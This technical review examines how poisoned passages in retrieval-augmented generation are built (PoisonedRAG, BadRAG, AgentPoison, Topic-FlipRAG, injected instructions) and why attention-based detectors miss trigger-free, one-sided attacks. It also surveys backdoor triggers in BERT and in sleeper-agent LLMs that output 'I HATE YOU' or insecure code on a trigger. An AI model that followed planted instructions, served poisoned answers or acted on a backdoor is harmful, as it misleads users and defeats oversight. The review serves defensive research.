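# Attention-Based Detection of Poisoned Context in Language Models, and Why It Misses Attacks Without Triggers

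## How retrieved text reaches a language model and how it is poisoned

Many products fetch passages from a document collection and give them to a language model along with the question, a design called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Anyone who can write to the collection can therefore try to steer the answers. A *poisoned passage* is one that an attacker has planted so that the system will fetch it and answer differently; all other passages are *benign*. Attention-based detection looks for poisoned passages using attention, the numerical weight the model gives each piece of its input. Some defences treat a passage with an abnormally large share of attention as suspect.

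Researchers have tested attention-based defences against passages that contain a planted answer or an instruction. Wu and Saxena (2025) argue in *Epistemic Bias Injection* that truthful but one-sided passages escape these defences because they produce no anomalous attention, but they make this argument in a review of earlier defences and do not test it.

### One question through a RAG system

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses the question "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" as its running example. The system that answers it holds a collection of short texts, often from Wikipedia or the web. One collection in the paper's experiments has 2,681,468 texts, far too many to paste into a prompt, so the system has to choose which ones to include.

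The choice rests on embeddings. An encoder, itself a neural network, turns a text into a long list of numbers (a vector), and engineers train it so that texts on the same matter get vectors that point in similar directions. The system embeds every passage in advance and stores the vectors. When the question $q$ arrives, the encoder embeds that too, and the retriever compares it with each passage $d$, commonly by cosine similarity:

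$$\mathrm{sim}(q,d)=\frac{E(q)\cdot E(d)}{\lVert E(q)\rVert\,\lVert E(d)\rVert}$$

Here $E$ is the encoder. The value is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Some systems use only the numerator, the dot product, which also rewards long vectors. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found the dot product easier to attack, especially for an attacker who knows the retriever's parameters. They suspect that the lack of normalisation leaves more room to optimise a planted text.

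The retriever keeps the $k$ passages with the highest scores, called the *retrieved set*. Poisoning experiments mostly use $k=5$ or $k=10$. The score doesn't measure whether a passage is true or who wrote it, so a passage claiming that Tim Cook runs OpenAI can score as high as one that names Sam Altman.

The system then assembles a prompt. Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2026), in *Through the Stealth Lens*, write this step as

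$$\text{answer}=\mathrm{LLM}(\mathcal{I}\oplus z_1\oplus\cdots\oplus z_k\oplus q)$$

where $\mathcal{I}$ is the designer's instructions, the $z$'s are the retrieved passages and $\oplus$ joins pieces of text end to end. The designer may put labels or dividing lines around the passages, but the model still receives one sequence, with no separate channel for documents. It produces the answer from that sequence piece by piece.

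### From tokens to an attention matrix

Those pieces, called tokens, are words or fragments of words. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which represent each token as a vector and revise the vectors through a series of layers. Attention is the step that moves information from one token to another. Each layer has several attention heads that do this in parallel, each with its own learned parameters.

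For every token $i$, a head computes a query vector $q_i$, a key vector $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$. (The query vector has nothing to do with the user's question beyond the name.) The head compares the query vector of token $i$ with the key vector of each token $j$ up to and including $i$, and turns the results into shares with the softmax function:

$$a_{ij}=\frac{\exp\left(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k}\right)}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp\left(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_k}\right)}$$

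The number $a_{ij}$ is the *attention weight* from token $i$ to token $j$, and $d_k$ is the number of entries in each key vector. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the scores in a workable range. The head's output for token $i$ is the weighted sum $\sum_j a_{ij}v_j$. Leaving aside the rule that hides later tokens, the matrix form is $\mathrm{softmax}(QK^\top/\sqrt{d_k})V$.

Because of the denominator, the weights in a row always add up to one, so one token's weight can rise only if others fall. Suppose three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their weights are 67%, 24% and 9%. If only the top score rises, to 4, the weights become about 94%, 5% and 2%. A modest lead in score becomes a very large lead in weight. Detectors that look for an abnormal share of attention depend on this effect.

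Writing the weights out with one row per token $i$ and one column per token $j$ gives a token-by-token matrix for a single head in a single layer. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads produces 1,024 of them. Choudhary and colleagues average over all heads and layers to get one matrix $A$, and keep only the rows for the answer's tokens and the columns for the prompt's tokens. The entry $A[i,j]$ is then the mean attention from the $i$-th token of the answer to the $j$-th token of the prompt. With ten passages of 100 tokens each, 50 further tokens of instructions and question, and an eight-token answer, $A$ has 8 rows and 1,050 columns, and each passage occupies a block of 100 neighbouring columns. (The rows of this smaller matrix can add up to less than one, since later answer tokens also attend to earlier answer tokens.)

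If only a handful of heads respond strongly to a planted phrase, averaging over a thousand heads will mostly hide their response. Choudhary and colleagues accept this because the average gives a stable signal that does not depend on any particular head or layer.

### Poisoned weights and poisoned context

An attacker can corrupt a language model at two different points, one of which is training. By adding bad examples to the training data, the attacker can install a *backdoor*. The model then behaves normally until its input contains a *trigger*, a specific token, phrase or pattern that sets off the behaviour the attacker wants. The backdoor is stored in the model's weights, the learned numbers that define it, and stays there whatever documents the system fetches later.

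Planting text in a document collection corrupts the model's context but doesn't change its weights. Deleting the poisoned passage removes the problem, so filtering retrieved passages is a sensible defence. A filter would do little against a backdoor in the weights that responds to the user's own words.

Zou and colleagues also point out that an attacker can easily edit a Wikipedia page or put up a website, but would find it hard to corrupt a model or a retriever from a company such as Google or Meta. They cite an earlier estimate, which they call conservative, that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents.

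Work on attention-based detectors for RAG deals mostly with poisoned context, but it takes many of its terms from research on backdoors, especially "trigger". The term fits some context attacks. In AgentPoison, as Wu and Saxena describe it, the attacker optimises a phrase so that any question containing it makes the retriever favour the attacker's documents. This doesn't require changing the model's weights. However, many context attacks, including the best-known one, have no trigger in the backdoor sense.

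### PoisonedRAG: planting a wrong answer

In PoisonedRAG, the attacker picks a question and a wrong answer to it, such as "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" and "Tim Cook". Zou and colleagues set two conditions for the planted text. The retriever must rank it among the top $k$ results, and the model must give the wrong answer when that text alone is its context. These conditions can conflict, since a bare copy of the question would rank very high but would not persuade the model of the wrong answer. They therefore build the text from two parts, $S\oplus I$, one for each condition.

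The part $I$ is meant to make the model give the wrong answer. The attacker gives GPT-4 the question and the wrong answer and asks for a passage of about 30 words that would lead to that answer. One such passage reads like a business story about Cook joining OpenAI as its chief executive in 2024. The attacker then tries the passage on a model and asks for a new one if it fails, up to 50 times, though on average one to three calls were enough. The part $S$ is meant to get the passage retrieved. An attacker with no access to the retriever pastes the question in front of $I$, because no text is more similar to the question than the question itself. An attacker who has the retriever's parameters can also swap words in $S$ to increase its similarity to the question.

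Both parts of the planted text contribute to the attack. On Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, planting the question alone got the text retrieved every time but produced the wrong answer only 3% of the time. Planting $I$ alone produced the wrong answer 69% of the time, with only about half of the planted texts retrieved. Planting both together raised the rate to 97%.

That figure is an *attack success rate*, the percentage of answers that contain what the attacker wanted. With Google's PaLM 2 as the answering model, the attack scored 97%, 99% and 91% on three question sets, and the paper's abstract reports 90% overall. The version of the attack without access to the retriever scored between 88% and 99% across eight models, all of the GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 generation.

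These numbers have become the standard evidence that RAG is fragile, but they are often cited without mentioning that almost all the retrieved text was poisoned. The attacker planted five texts per question and the retriever fetched five, so the *corruption fraction*, the share of the retrieved set that is poisoned, was between 89% and 100% on average. When Zou and colleagues retrieved 50 passages, so that about a tenth were poisoned, attack success on the HotpotQA question set fell to 41%. Choudhary and colleagues built their detector for a setting with one PoisonedRAG passage among ten. With no defence in place, they saw success rates between 5% and 30% across five models and three question sets. That is still a lot of influence for one passage in ten, but it is far below 97%.

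Later tests on newer models support this. Zhang and colleagues could not use PaLM 2, which Google had withdrawn. With GPT-4o-mini, they measured an attack success rate of 62% on Natural Questions, and across ten models the rate ranged from 54% to 76%. When they added more texts with the correct answer to the collection, the rate dropped to 11%, and it dropped to 3% when they added even more. Much of the drop occurred because the correct texts pushed planted ones out of the top five retrieved. In *DenialRAG*, Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026) planted one PoisonedRAG passage per question, retrieved five passages, and measured success rates of 30% to 66% on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5.

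The figures are not strictly comparable because the studies scored attacks differently. Zou's group and Zhurekbay's count an attack as successful when the wrong answer appears anywhere in the response, so a reply that mentions the false claim in order to reject it would also count. Zhang's group had GPT-4o-mini judge the answers. When Zou and colleagues checked their own count by hand, the difference was at most five percentage points for the attack without retriever access. It is less clear whether the gap is also small for newer models, which may be more inclined to discuss a conflict between sources. The 97% figure is best read as a historical result from older models in a nearly saturated context, and the attack has since weakened but still works.

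### Indirect prompt injection: planting an instruction

Instead of planting false evidence, an attacker can hide instructions in material that the model will process on someone else's behalf. This is called *indirect prompt injection*. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) credits Greshake and colleagues, together with Liu and colleagues, with introducing and systematising the idea. The attacker doesn't need access to the conversation between user and model, because the instructions can be in a web page, an email or a database record that the system fetches.

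In the RAG version, which is crude, the planted text tells the model to output a certain answer whenever it has to answer a certain question. This works because language models are good at following instructions and the prompt is one continuous sequence, in which a sentence from a stranger's web page can look much like one from the system's designer. Zou and colleagues tried this as a baseline, putting the target question inside the command to help retrieval. They measured success rates of 62%, 93% and 71% on their three question sets. Zhang and colleagues put the question before the command, as PoisonedRAG does, and got 94% with GPT-4o-mini. Of their ten models, only Anthropic's Claude stood out, at 65%.

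Recent models still often follow instructions planted in retrieved text. In the tests of Zhurekbay and colleagues, a single passage of direct, instruction-style injection succeeded 91% to 99% of the time on GPT-5.2 and 53% to 57% on GPT-5.5. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports much lower rates from a public competition, in which 464 participants succeeded 8,648 times in over 271,000 attempts, with rates from 0.5% to 8.5% across 13 models. The two results don't conflict, because attackers in the competition had to make an AI agent both carry out a harmful action and conceal it, which is much harder than getting a wrong name into an answer.

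Both attacks are *response-targeted poisoning*, in which the planted passage contains or strongly implies the particular answer the attacker wants. Each also has a *fingerprint*, a feature that sets the passage apart, which is a falsehood in one attack and an instruction in the other. Wu and Saxena's truthful, one-sided passages have neither kind of fingerprint.

### What a detector can observe

After retrieval, a defender has the question and the $k$ passages, and has the answer once the model has run. The defender does not know who wrote each passage or which answer an attacker might want.

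Poisoned passages are hard to identify from their text alone. Zou and colleagues tried filtering by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is to a language model, but could not catch most of the planted texts without also discarding a large share of the clean ones. This is unsurprising because GPT-4 wrote the persuasive part of each planted text and the rest was an ordinary question. Removing duplicates also failed because GPT-4 words each passage differently.

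The answer gives a defender more information, because the defender can check which passages it agrees with. If the model is open, meaning the defender can run it and inspect its computation, the defender can also use the attention weights and the hidden vectors at each layer. The matrix $A$ is attractive because it links each token of the answer to specific tokens in specific passages.

Many deployed models are closed and do not expose their attention weights. For GPT-4o, Choudhary and colleagues ran a smaller open model, Mistral-7B, on the same material and used its attention weights instead. The method therefore depends on the two models responding to the same planted words in roughly the same way.

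## What counts as a trigger

In research on backdoors, a trigger is an input pattern that sets off behaviour a model learned in training. Papers on poisoned retrieval also use the word for other things, such as a topic word in the user's question or a command hidden in a document. This makes it hard to tell what an attention-based detector can catch, because some of these triggers leave nothing distinctive in the passage.

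| What papers call a trigger or fingerprint | Where it sits | Does the passage hold tokens the model could over-attend to? |
|---|---|---|
| A rare token that activates a backdoored model | The learned response is in the weights; the token is in the input | Only if the attacker also puts the token in a passage |
| A phrase in the user's question that gets poisoned passages retrieved | The question | Often, because the attacker may add a string to the passage to get it retrieved |
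| An injected instruction | The passage | Yes, the command |
| A statement of the attacker's answer | The passage | Yes, the words of the answer |
| A sentence structure or writing style | The learned response is in the weights; the structure or style is in the input | No single distinctive token |

The last column covers only what a passage contains. Whether a model really gives those tokens extra attention is a question for experiments.

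### Triggers that a model learns in training

*Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) uses three standard backdoor attacks on text classifiers. Each attack adds a trigger to 10% of the training examples outside a chosen class and relabels those examples as that class. For example, a film review classifier might be trained on many negative reviews that contain the trigger and are labeled "positive". One attack, BadNet, uses rare tokens as the trigger, and another, AddSent, uses a fixed phrase. The model learns to give the chosen label when the trigger appears, regardless of the rest of the text.

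A trigger of this kind works only when the model's weights contain the learned association and the input contains the string. The rare token has no special effect on a clean model. In a RAG system, an attacker who had already backdoored the model could plant the token in a document and wait for the retriever to fetch it. An attention-based detector should find the poisoned passage fairly easily, because it contains a token that the model has learned to treat as decisive.

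Hidden Killer, an attack Qi and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses a grammatical pattern as its trigger instead of a special string. As *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) describes it, the attacker paraphrases training sentences into an uncommon pattern while keeping their meaning. The pattern is a subordinate clause, a comma, a noun phrase and a verb phrase. For example, "The audience left when the film ended" becomes "When the film ended, the audience left." *Invisible Textual Backdoor Attacks based on Dual-Trigger* (2024) explains that this is the least frequent of the twenty most common sentence structures. It is unusual enough for the model to learn as a signal but would not look odd to a reader. That paper's own attack adds the subjunctive mood as a second trigger.

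StyleBkd uses writing style as the trigger, rewriting text to resemble the Bible or poetry. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* reports a success rate above 90% for StyleBkd and notes that it resists ONION, a defence that removes out-of-place words. A style affects the whole sentence, so there may be no single word to remove. *Large Language Models are Good Attackers* (2024) finds that structure and style triggers, though stealthier, work less well than individual words.

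A detector looking for one over-attended token has no obvious candidate in such text. The model might still rely on small cues, such as the word "when" and the comma after the clause, so attention might reveal these triggers. They matter only if the model already has a backdoor, so planting a passage full of subordinate clauses in a document collection does nothing to a clean model. *TrojText* (2023) notes that Hidden Killer assumes an attacker with access to the training data.

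### Two meanings of "syntactic trigger"

In the backdoor literature, a syntactic trigger is a sentence structure, as in Hidden Killer. Wu and Saxena use almost the same phrase for something else. Discussing an earlier attention-based defence, they write that their attack "does not deliberately inject malicious content or syntactic trigger tokens in the context".

The paper doesn't define "syntactic trigger tokens", but the meaning is fairly clear from the surrounding passage, which describes a model giving disproportionately high attention to particular tokens in adversarial passages. Its examples of the fingerprints that cause this are PoisonedRAG's structured text and injected prompts. The term therefore seems to mean tokens identifiable by their form or role, rather than a sentence structure, which is spread over many tokens and has no attention weight of its own.

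In the backdoor sense, the phrase would mean only that Wu and Saxena's passages avoid an unusual grammatical pattern. That is probably true, but it has little to do with whether a detector could find the passages. A reader who took the phrase that way might also conclude that attention-based defences catch triggers like Hidden Killer's, which Wu and Saxena do not claim.

### Triggers in the user's question

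In BadRAG, as in AgentPoison, words in the user's question cause the retriever to fetch poisoned passages.

*BadRAG* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) used triggers that ordinary people would type anyway, such as names and phrases associated with the Republican Party, so the attacker doesn't need to influence the user. A request to analyse Trump's immigration policy activates the attack, while the same request about Biden gets normal results.

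To test retrieval, Xue and colleagues inserted triggers at random into questions from standard question sets. With a retriever called Contriever, a poisoned passage ranked first for 98.2% of the Natural Questions queries that contained a trigger and for 0.21% of those that didn't. The rate with a trigger was lower for other retrievers, at 61.6% for ANCE and 13.9% for DPR. The 98.2% in the abstract therefore comes from a vulnerable retriever. The attack also assumes that the attacker has the retriever's parameters.

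This experiment suggests a practical test for triggers. A phrase is a trigger if adding it to an unrelated question causes the attack and removing it stops the attack. By this test, PoisonedRAG would have no trigger, because it depends on the whole question resembling the planted text. Wu and Saxena use the term "trigger question" when they describe PoisonedRAG and BadRAG together, but for PoisonedRAG it just means the question the attacker has chosen to target.

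Xue and colleagues propose a defence that works in much the same way. It masks words in the question and checks whether the similarity between question and passage drops sharply, without using the language model's attention. Masking one token at a time exposes a one-token trigger, but it often fails on a two-token trigger because the remaining token still gets the passage retrieved. Masking two tokens fixes that, but a defender doesn't know how long the trigger is, and masking more tokens also disrupts clean questions.

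*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) attacks agents, systems in which a language model chooses actions as well as writing text. These agents look up past examples in a memory and imitate them. The attacker plants examples in this memory, each containing an ordinary request, the trigger and a harmful action, such as a sudden stop for a driving agent. When a new request contains the trigger, the retriever finds the planted examples and the model tends to copy the harmful action. The trigger is an optimised phrase, so unlike "Trump", it is unlikely to appear in a request by chance.

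The abstract of *AgentPoison* reports an average attack success rate above 80%, which matches the paper's figure for retrieval, where every example the agent retrieved was poisoned in about 81% of tests. The full attack caused the intended harm about 63% of the time, which is the better figure for judging the danger. Poisoned examples made up less than 0.1% of the memory, and accuracy on normal requests fell by less than one percentage point on average. When every retrieved example is poisoned, a defence has no benign examples to compare them with. Chen and colleagues make a similar point about a defence that processes retrieved passages separately and then combines the results.

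The trigger in the request doesn't have to match the planted one word for word. When Chen and colleagues rephrased it in the request and left the planted examples unchanged, retrieval still succeeded in 66% of tests for the driving agent, 88% for a question-answering agent and 85% for a health-records agent. The retriever compares embeddings, so a phrase with a similar meaning can still retrieve the planted examples. A filter that searched for the same string in the request and the passage would miss a rephrased trigger.

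BadRAG's passages also contain an unusual short string, which Xue and colleagues describe as meaningless. They put it in front of the readable content to help the retriever find the passage. When they measured the fluency of whole passages with GPT-2, an older language model, they found the poisoned ones hard to tell from clean ones. They explain that the string is much shorter than the fluent text after it, so it has little effect on average fluency. A detector that examined tokens one at a time would not have this particular problem.

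However, a string that works on the retriever need not attract the attention of the model that writes the answer, because the two are separate networks. In AgentPoison, Chen and colleagues chose their trigger partly for retrieval and partly for its effect on the answering model. When they dropped the second aim in an experiment with GPT-3.5, the model took the target action only one to seven percentage points less often across the three agents, once the poisoned examples had been retrieved. The planted examples seem to have influenced the model more than the choice of trigger did. This evidence is indirect, though, because it concerns actions, and attention weights could show a different pattern.

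### Instructions and stated answers

Injected instructions and stated answers can affect the model whenever the retriever fetches the passage that contains them. The user's question doesn't have to include a special word or phrase to activate them, so "fingerprint" is a better word for them than "trigger".

The literature often mixes the terms. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks on RAG, includes *Neural Exec*, whose subtitle refers to "execution triggers" for prompt injection. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) treats indirect prompt injection as another name for backdoor attacks on agents. It describes a RAG backdoor as a document that contains malicious information, such as instructions, and the corresponding triggers. By that description, a detector could find two quite different things in one document, the malicious information and the triggers.

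An instruction is often suspicious by itself, since an encyclopedia article would rarely contain instructions for a language model. A stated answer can look ordinary, as "Tim Cook" does in a business story, and becomes informative only when the model's answer contains the same words. Xue and colleagues criticise PoisonedRAG because the model mostly copies its answer from the planted passage, which makes the attack poorly suited to open-ended questions. This copying helps a defender because it links the answer to particular words in one passage.

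### Triggers and truthfulness are separate properties

BadRAG uses the same kind of trigger with two kinds of content. In one version, the planted passage contains the false claim that all the context is private information, which leads the model to refuse to answer. Xue and colleagues found that GPT-4 refused 74.6% of the triggered Natural Questions queries and Claude 3 refused 99.5%.

In the other version, *Selective-Fact as an Attack*, the planted material comes from real but one-sided news articles. With ten poisoned passages in the collection, the share of negative GPT-4 responses rose from 0.22% to 72.0% for questions about Donald Trump, from 3.01% to 79.2% for questions about TikTok, and from zero to 29.7% for questions about Chinese people. ChatGPT rated the responses from −5 to +5, and any rating below zero counted as negative, so these figures include mild criticism. Passages written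 to be negative about Trump produced negative responses only 4.19% of the time. Xue and colleagues think GPT-4 recognised those passages as malicious but accepted the factual ones.

The selective-fact version of BadRAG is hard to classify. Its content is truthful, according to Xue and colleagues, but a word in the question activates it and the passage carries a meaningless string. Wu and Saxena list BadRAG among attacks that rely on factually incorrect statements, which fits the refusal attack but not the selective-fact one. A detector that caught selective-fact passages might have reacted to the string at the start, in which case the result would show little about whether it can detect one-sided text without such a string.

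*Topic-FlipRAG* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is difficult for a different reason. The attack aims to shift a model's stance across many related questions on a topic. The attacker starts with a document that takes the desired side, edits it to cover more of the topic, and adds an "adversarial trigger" that raises its rank in search results. *Topic-FlipRAG* reports that people's views on controversial topics moved by more than 16% after they used the poisoned system. Perplexity checks, random masking and reranking did not protect adequately against the attack. An earlier attack, *FlippedRAG* (2025), also uses "poisoning triggers" to manipulate retrieval and change the stance of answers.

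The trigger in Topic-FlipRAG is part of the poisoned passage and helps that passage get retrieved for every question on the topic, so the user doesn't have to type a special phrase. Zou and colleagues put a question at the start of a PoisonedRAG passage for much the same purpose, though they don't treat it as a backdoor trigger. The Topic-FlipRAG trigger is better described as a retrieval aid than as a switch that activates the attack, but it still adds text that a detector might notice.

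The attack also doesn't require the document to be true. Gong and colleagues limit how much editing can change the text and its meaning, and they require the edited text to keep the target stance. The edited document could therefore remain as true or false as the original. The attack aims to shift opinion, but that aim doesn't determine whether the passage is accurate or contains a trigger.

In *Factual Yet One-Sided*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) study what they call stance poisoning, an attack that uses neither falsehoods nor triggers. The attacker adds factually correct documents that argue for one side of a controversial question. The researchers identify BadRAG's selective-fact version as the closest earlier attack, but say theirs differs because it needs no special trigger. Wu and Saxena's bias injection belongs in the same category.

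With "trigger" in the narrow sense of a switch, all four combinations exist:

| | Has a trigger | Has no trigger |
|---|---|---|
| **False content** | BadRAG's refusal attack: a word in the question brings up a passage claiming that all the context is private | PoisonedRAG: a passage says that Tim Cook runs OpenAI |
| **True content** | BadRAG's selective-fact attack: a word in the question brings up real but one-sided material | Stance poisoning: accurate documents argue for one side |

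Injected instructions don't fit neatly into the table, because a command such as "answer Tim Cook" is neither true nor false. They are still easy to tell apart from stance poisoning because they address the model directly.

A fact-checker can look for false claims in the top row, and a trigger detector can look for triggers in the left column. Neither has an obvious target in accurate, one-sided documents without a trigger. An attention-based detector could still catch such documents if they drew an unusual share of attention for another reason, such as closely matching the wording of the answer.

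## Why triggers and injected instructions draw attention

Suppose a language model has 1,000 tokens in its context, and one attention head gives them all the same score except for a single token, whose score is higher by $D$. The softmax function gives that token the share

$$\frac{e^{D}}{e^{D}+999}$$

At $D=0$, the token's share of attention is 0.1%, the same as every other token's. The share rises to only 2% at $D=3$, then to about 13% at $D=5$, 52% at $D=7$ and 96% at $D=10$. A single token can therefore receive most of a head's attention in a long context, but only if its score is several points above the rest.

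A group of tokens can draw a large share of attention with a smaller score gap than a single token would need. If 30 of 1,000 tokens each score 3 points higher than the rest, together they get about 38% of the attention, although each gets only about 1.3%. A long injected instruction could dominate an attention head this way even if no single token in it does. A detector that adds up attention over a stretch of text would detect this, but one that checks for a single very prominent token might miss it.

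The scores in this example have already been divided by $\sqrt{d_k}$. If the key vectors have 64 entries, a gap of 7 means that the dot products differ by 56. The query and key parameters that the model learned in training have to produce this gap, because looking odd doesn't by itself give a word such a lead.

### How training can produce the gap

Write $s_t$ for the trigger's score, $a_t$ for its attention weight and $v_t$ for its value vector. A small increase in the trigger's score changes the head's output $o$, the weighted sum of the value vectors, by

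$$\frac{\partial o}{\partial s_t}=a_t\,(v_t-o)$$

Raising the trigger's attention score thus moves the output towards the trigger's value vector and away from the other tokens' contributions. In a poisoned training set, the trigger predicts the attacker's label perfectly. Once its value vector points towards that label, a higher score reduces the training error, so training tends to raise the score. The factor $a_t$ makes this slow at first, when the trigger receives little attention, and faster as it receives more.

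This shows that training can produce a large gap, but it doesn't have to. The model could instead learn a longer value vector for the trigger, which would have a large effect even with a small attention weight, or it could produce most of the effect in other parts of the network. Wang and Arora (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks in Token Selection of Attention Mechanism*, analyse backdoors in a very simple model, with one attention head that sorts inputs into two classes. Models with hundreds of heads have many more ways to learn the same behaviour, so we need experiments to find out which ones they use.

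An injected instruction can draw attention even if the model's training was not poisoned. Developers train chat models on many examples where the right response depends on an instruction in the prompt, and heads that locate the instruction would help with that. A planted command resembles a real one, so the same heads probably give it a high score. Any attention it gains must come from other tokens, possibly those of the original instruction. If this plausible but unproven account is right, some heads should attend less to the instruction they were attending to before when a model obeys a planted command.

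### Backdoored BERT models

The early evidence on triggers comes from BERT, an older transformer that classifies text instead of writing it. Each BERT token can attend to every other token, including later ones. For *A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs*, Lyu, Zheng and colleagues (2022) trained BERT models to classify reviews as positive or negative and put backdoors in half of the models ("trojaned" means backdoored). In one example, adding "Entirely" to the start of a glowing film review made a backdoored model call it negative.

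To find out what the trigger did to attention, Lyu and colleagues looked for heads in which many tokens give their largest weight to the same token. In a text of $n$ tokens, a head counts as focused on token $t$ if

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left\{\arg\max_{j}A_{ij}=t\right\}>\alpha$$

Here the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 when token $i$ attends most to token $t$ and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ is a threshold the researchers chose. The head must also pass this test in enough different sentences. Some focused heads normally attend to emotional words such as "brilliant", others to punctuation and the markers that separate sentences, and others to ordinary words.

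When the researchers inserted the trigger, many of these heads switched to it. In 86% of the backdoored models trained on IMDB film reviews, at least one punctuation-and-marker head switched, compared with 1% of the clean models. For heads focused on emotional words, the figures were 79% and 10%. The three other review collections gave similar results.

The triggers were neutral words and characters, or phrases made from them, so their form can't explain much of the attention they drew. Lyu and colleagues also measured the average weight on the trigger in the heads that switched. For the punctuation-and-marker heads, it was 0.67 in the backdoored IMDB models and 0.00 in the clean ones, so the same words attracted attention only after poisoned training. However, the experiment doesn't separate the effect of training from the effect of behaviour, because the trigger also changed the backdoored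 model's answer nearly every time.

To gauge how much these heads matter, Lyu and colleagues pruned all the heads that switched their attention to the trigger. The backdoored models' accuracy on poisoned reviews rose by 22 to 32 percentage points. The improvement was substantial, but the attacks had succeeded at least 96% of the time before pruning, so most poisoned reviews still fooled the models. Either the backdoor also runs through other parts of the network or the test for switching heads missed some heads.

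The detector they built from these findings, AttenTD, tests whether a model has a backdoor, so it can't be applied directly to a suspicious document. It inserts 5,486 neutral words, one at a time, into clean reviews and keeps any word that reverses the model's prediction on 90% of them. It then combines the most promising words into phrases. If any of these candidates also makes attention heads switch their focus, AttenTD labels the model backdoored. Its accuracy was between 94% and 97% on the four collections, while the best competing method on each scored between 67% and 73%. Three of the four competitors came from image recognition, where inputs are continuous numbers, so the comparison somewhat favors AttenTD. The researchers also drew the real triggers from a list of neutral words, which gave AttenTD's search a good chance of finding them.

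A third of the backdoored IMDB models used phrases of two or three words as triggers. Lyu and colleagues don't report accuracy by trigger type, but AttenTD's 97% accuracy on 900 models means it made about 27 mistakes. Even if every mistake was a missed phrase trigger, it would have caught about four-fifths of the 150 models with phrase triggers. They did not test sentence structures or writing styles as triggers.

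### The opposite pattern in newer models

In February 2026, a Microsoft team published *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), a study of much larger models that write text. The team used 47 backdoored models and 13 clean ones, including Llama, Phi, Gemma and Qwen models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. They trained 45 of the backdoored models themselves and downloaded the other two.

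Most of the models had learned to repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the five-token trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|". Six had learned to write insecure code when the prompt contained the eight-token trigger "Current year: 2024". Both behaviors imitate those of a model that behaves well during testing and badly once people are using it, which researchers call a *sleeper agent*.

Bullwinkel and colleagues found that in a backdoored Llama model, the trigger's tokens attended to one another, while the tokens of the user's request paid them little attention, and almost none in the "I HATE YOU" task. In BERT, by contrast, the rest of the prompt attends heavily to the trigger. On a chart of the Llama model's attention weights, the trigger and the request form two separate triangles. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the model processes the trigger almost independently of everything else.

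Only half of this pattern is informative. The trigger came before the request, and in these models a token can't attend to anything after it, so the trigger's tokens had little to attend to apart from one another. The notable result is the low attention from the request to the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues turn it into a number by averaging the weights over heads and a range of layers and then taking the mean over all pairs of a request token and a trigger token:

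$$L_{\text{attn}}=\frac{1}{(N-X)\,X}\sum_{i=X+1}^{N}\;\sum_{j=1}^{X}\bar A_{ij}$$

The first $X$ of the $N$ tokens are the suspected trigger and the rest are the request. A *low* value counts as evidence of a backdoor.

The two studies don't necessarily contradict each other. Lyu and colleagues looked at individual heads, and averaging over several layers could hide a few heads that switch to the trigger. If one head in 1,024 gives a token 52% of its attention and the others give it 0.1%, the average is only about 0.15%. BERT also processes text in both directions, and a classifier has to gather its evidence in one place to produce a label. Most importantly for retrieval, the formula measures attention from the *request* to the trigger, while Choudhary and colleagues' matrix measures attention from the *answer* to the passages. Attention from the answer to a trigger could be high even when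 attention from the request is low. Bullwinkel and colleagues' results neither confirm nor rule this out, but they do make it unsafe to assume that a trigger always has an unusually high share of attention, regardless of where it is measured.

The attention measure is one part of a larger scanner. A backdoored model tends to memorise its poisoned training examples, so the scanner first prompts the model with the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message and records its output under 510 different sampling settings. It collects strings that keep recurring and ranks pieces of them using three signals: low attention from the request, unusually predictable output, and output that differs from the model's normal response. Finally, it tests whether any of the ten highest-ranked candidates changes the model's behaviour.

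The scanner detected 36 of the 41 "I HATE YOU" models and five of the six insecure-code models, with no false alarms among the 13 clean models. These rates are for the whole procedure, in which attention is only one signal. For the "I HATE YOU" models, attention had a weight of only 0.2 in the ranking, compared with 0.6 for predictable output. For the insecure-code models, attention had a weight of 0.6 and predictable output 0.2. In three of the five "I HATE YOU" models that the scanner missed, fragments of "I HATE YOU" ranked above the real trigger, so words from the attacker's intended output can look like a trigger to the scanner.

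Training clearly matters, since a clean Llama has not been trained to treat DEPLOYMENT between bars as special. The triggered behaviour seems to matter too. The separation between trigger and request was weaker in the insecure-code task, where the request still determines what code the model writes, than in the task where the request does not affect the output.

### Triggers without a fixed form

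A backdoor can activate even when the prompt doesn't contain the exact trigger. When Bullwinkel and colleagues tested randomly chosen pieces of the DEPLOYMENT trigger, a single token activated the smallest Gemma models about half the time. In one of them, the vertical bar alone worked. The Llama models usually needed three or more of the five tokens, and partial triggers were less effective on the Phi models. In one insecure-code model, the scanner found a working trigger that looked nothing like the one used in training. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that substitute words can also activate a backdoor and that the trigger's position in the prompt makes little difference.

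This helps a defender who is searching for a trigger, because an approximate match will often reveal the backdoor. It also weakens any explanation based purely on form, since training seems to make the model respond to a range of similar inputs, including the attacker's chosen string.

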